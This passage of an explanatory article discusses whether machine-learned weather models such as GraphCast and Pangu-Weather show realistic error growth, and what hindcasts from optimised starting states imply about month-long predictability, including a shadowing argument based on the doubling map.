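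Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in the four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which take steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With shorter steps, tiny errors grew faster, and the useful forecast shrank from 9.3 days to 2.0. This result is harder to interpret than the one for Lorenz's model because the one-hour version takes 24 steps for each step of the 24-hour version, so its mistakes have more opportunities to accumulate. Its developers also intended it only for filling in the hours between longer steps, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it reproduces the real butterfly effect.

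They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. One of these could reconstruct the 6.5 days before a given day with useful accuracy, while a forward version could predict the 9.1 days after it. Physics-based equations fail almost immediately when run backwards, because friction and mixing then amplify the small differences they normally smooth out. The backward network's success is further evidence that these models learn a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

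### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting state would let a model forecast the real weather far beyond two weeks. They used a version of GraphCast with a grid spacing of one degree, or about 110 km, and 732 start times in 2020, a year outside its training data. For each start time, they ran a forecast from the ERA5 state and compared it with ERA5 for the following days. They then calculated how each number in the starting state affected the error, adjusted the state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times.

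When Vonich and Hakim optimised the starting states for 14 days of weather, the squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 start times, they extended the optimisation to 32 days. The anomaly correlation of the 500-millibar height stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and the forecasts still had some detectable skill at 33 days. Their adjustments to the starting states were no larger than typical errors in weather analyses. They also checked that the forecasts had not simply become smoother, and obtained similar results with a second reconstruction of past weather.

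Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting states required knowing the weather of the following weeks. But Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors ruined every forecast after two weeks, no such starting states should exist. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large-scale flow only weakly, and that large-scale weather may be predictable for at least a month. In that case, the slow growth of tiny errors in machine-learned models would be realistic.

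The other possibility is that the adjusted states compensate for errors in GraphCast. To test this, Vonich and Hakim started Pangu-Weather from the same states. After four days, the adjustments had reduced the squared error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, and some of the Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. Their earlier study of a single heatwave in 2021 had suggested that model error was unimportant, because the two models improved by similar amounts. The new result weakens that conclusion.

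The comparison is somewhat biased against the adjusted states. GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart and Pangu-Weather from one, so half of the adjustments were lost. Pangu-Weather also doesn't use vertical velocity and has a finer grid. Some of the adjustments probably correct real errors in ERA5. On average, the adjustments strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other studies suggest that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. However, adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjusted states correct a mixture of analysis error and model error.

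Even a perfect match over a month would not show that the weather is predictable for a month. Suppose a real system follows the doubling map but also receives a small random push eₙ at each step, representing the effect of unseen eddies:

x → 2x + eₙ mod 1

A model without the pushes, started from the true state x₀, soon goes wrong. But if it starts from

x₀ + e₀/2 + e₁/4 + e₂/8 + …

it never differs from the real system by more than the largest push. This starting state depends on pushes that haven't happened yet, so no forecaster could find it in advance. The long match is an example of shadowing, and it is compatible with a short forecast horizon. The experiments with GraphCast may have found starting states of this kind, in which case they would say little about how strongly small eddies affect the large-scale flow.

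Limited measurement precision would also prevent forecasters from using such states. Vonich and Hakim found that differences between two GraphCast runs shrink for the first three days and then double about once a day. By day 27 they have doubled about 24 times, growing by a factor of 17 million. Even if GraphCast were a perfect model, a forecaster would need to know the right starting state far more precisely than any weather analysis provides. Vonich and Hakim had to switch from single to double precision to optimise forecasts beyond 14 days. They leave open whether anyone can identify such states in real time.

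Selz and Craig mention the study as an alternative view, but consider physics-based models more reliable on this question because the machine-learned ones contradict known physics and each other. A more direct test would be to start a physics-based model from the adjusted states, as Vonich and Hakim propose. If its forecasts improved as much as GraphCast's did, errors specific to GraphCast could not explain most of the gain. But to show that the real limit is longer, forecasters would have to find the better starting states without using the weather that followed.
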